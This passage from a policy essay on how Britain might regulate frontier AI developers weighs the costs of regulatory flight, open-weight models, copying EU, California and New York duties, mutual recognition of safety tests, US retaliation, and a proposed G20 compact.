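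Closing the British market to a model would not keep its effects out, because a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a British hospital. For this reason, the Tony Blair Institute thought that measures which only slow or restrict the use of models in the UK "do little to improve AI safety". This is a good argument against banning particular models to make the country safe, but a weaker one against a duty to disclose, because a developer's warning about its model's new abilities helps British hospitals prepare for attacks from anywhere.

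Open-weight models are harder for Britain to regulate. People can download them for free, so their developers may have no British revenue to lose. The committee expects Chinese open-weight models to spread quickly because they are cheap and easy to adopt, and warns that systems developed abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy.

### When a developer would leave

Ritchie and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which companies may give up the British market if Britain demands something they do not already do elsewhere. A company has a financial reason to leave when complying would cost more than its British profit. Suppose the large laboratory makes 4 percent of its sales in Britain, or $800 million a year, and a quarter of that is profit. It would pay a $5 million compliance bill to keep $200 million. But if a British rule delayed each of its two yearly releases worldwide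 by a month, at $164 million per delay, the total of $328 million would exceed its British profit. It would then probably release in other countries first and in Britain later. The small firm, with British sales of only $1.6 million, would leave rather than pay the $5 million bill.

This calculation leaves out precedent. A company might refuse a demand it could easily afford to meet, because agreeing would lead other governments to demand the same. The Tony Blair Institute raised this concern about access to models: if Britain insisted on seeing a developer's trade secrets, countries less able to protect them might insist too. A developer is more likely to let a government test a model on the developer's own computers than to hand over a copy.

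Companies have withheld AI products from European users several times, but mostly in disputes over laws that were not specific to AI. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. That year Meta also withheld an image-reading version of its Llama model from the EU and complained of unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute was over using Europeans' personal data for training. Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, where data protection law is much the same, so how regulators behave may matter as much as the text of the law.

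The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they did not directly cause any of these decisions, though some companies may have anticipated them. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Meta later refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta is still bound by the Act and may find compliance more expensive without the code. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing models since the state's law took effect in January 2026. Neither law requires a licence or a long wait, so these cases do not show that companies would accept either.

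The US government caused the first of Britain's two clearest losses of access, in June 2026, and probably the second, in September. Neither can be blamed on British frontier legislation, because there was none.

### Copying duties from the EU and California

Britain could keep developers' costs low by requiring only what they have already promised or are required to do elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues recommend aligning its rules with the companies' Seoul commitments and the EU's requirements. Companies tend to follow EU rules worldwide because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two, and Ritchie and colleagues think this "Brussels Effect" is more likely than a London one. Wharton writes that California's law may have a similar influence.

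The same effect weakens the case for copying foreign rules. If a developer already tests its models to European standards everywhere, British users benefit without a British law. People in Britain can also read California's transparency reports, so requiring developers to publish them again in Britain would add almost nothing. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, these reports cover a model's intended uses and restrictions as well as its risks.

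California's developers send their incident reports privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so British authorities may learn of a report only if someone passes it on. A British law could require developers to send them the same report at the same time, which would cost very little. The law would also let a British regulator punish a company that hid an incident, instead of leaving enforcement to California's attorney general. It would remain in force if Congress overrode the state laws. Giving AISI access to models would be a further gain, because the European Commission's power to examine them belongs to the Commission alone.

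Ministers would have to choose which foreign law to copy, since New York's incident-reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York also requires developers to register, lets its regulators write detailed rules, and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, three times California's maximum. A company that has built a reporting system for New York could use it to meet a British deadline of 72 hours at little extra cost, so Britain would gain nothing by copying California's longer deadline.

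The foreign laws may also change. Besides the proposals already described, Governor Newsom's panel wants California to set baseline standards itself and to be able to order an emergency shutdown, Random Length News reports. If a British Act referred to Californian law, amendments in California would change the duties in Britain. If the Act copied the present text, the two laws would diverge once California amended its own. The Act could instead state its own duties and let the regulator accept a foreign report or audit that met them.

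The Tony Blair Institute would have Britain accept safety tests from any country that signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Companies would then have to repeat fewer tests and open their models to fewer governments. The MHRA already has a similar arrangement with its American counterpart for medical devices. Doing the same for frontier models would save money but give up some of Britain's strength in testing, and another government's testers may miss a fault that AISI would find. It would make more sense for Britain to accept foreign paperwork but keep running its own tests.

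Australia may soon provide evidence of how companies respond to regulation in a smaller market. Its government set aside its proposed guardrails in December 2025, but on 10 November 2026 it announced that frontier companies operating there would have to accept independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce these requirements. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a parliamentary committee's ideas for implementing them. Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer, and companies that train their models abroad could comply through the international network of AI safety institutes. None of this is law yet. If Britain and Australia adopted the same duties and accepted each other's evaluations, a developer would save little by leaving only one of the two markets, and leaving both would mean a larger loss.

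### American pressure and the Manchester Compact

A British law would apply mainly to American companies, so the Trump administration might retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. His threat was not about frontier safety, and the administration would find it harder to call a British duty discriminatory if New York imposed the same one. But it could still impose tariffs, and these might hurt British exporters in other industries, such as cars or whisky.

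The US government showed in June that it can restrict access to the models, which gives it another way to apply pressure. Losing access might hurt Britain more than a tariff would, particularly if hospitals and banks had come to depend on the models. This gives ministers a reason to begin with duties that American states already impose, and to explain them to the US government before introducing a bill. It is a much weaker reason to have no law, because the US government restricted access in June for its own reasons.

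Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact might avoid such a dispute if the G20 agreed to it at its summit, which IBTimes UK dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. A shared standard would deal with several of the economic objections, because developers could use one definition of an incident and one set of tests in every large market, and could not avoid them by relocating. According to 10 Downing Street, Britain will offer AISI's expertise to other countries to help bring this about.

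Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead this effort but needs both the United States and China on board. Both countries endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI but created no binding duties. China did not join the later Seoul declaration, but it signed the 2025 Paris declaration, which Britain and the United States declined to sign. Burnham's chances look poorer now because Trump rejects international guardrails and has made beating China in AI a national priority, as the Associated Press reports.

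The G20 works by consensus, so American objections could reduce the compact to a statement of principles. Britain, the EU, Australia and other willing countries could still agree a common incident form and accept each other's audits without American approval. Even an ambitious compact would not bind a developer in Britain until Parliament gave it legal force. If ministers waited for the summit before drafting a bill, British duties would be unlikely to begin before 2029.
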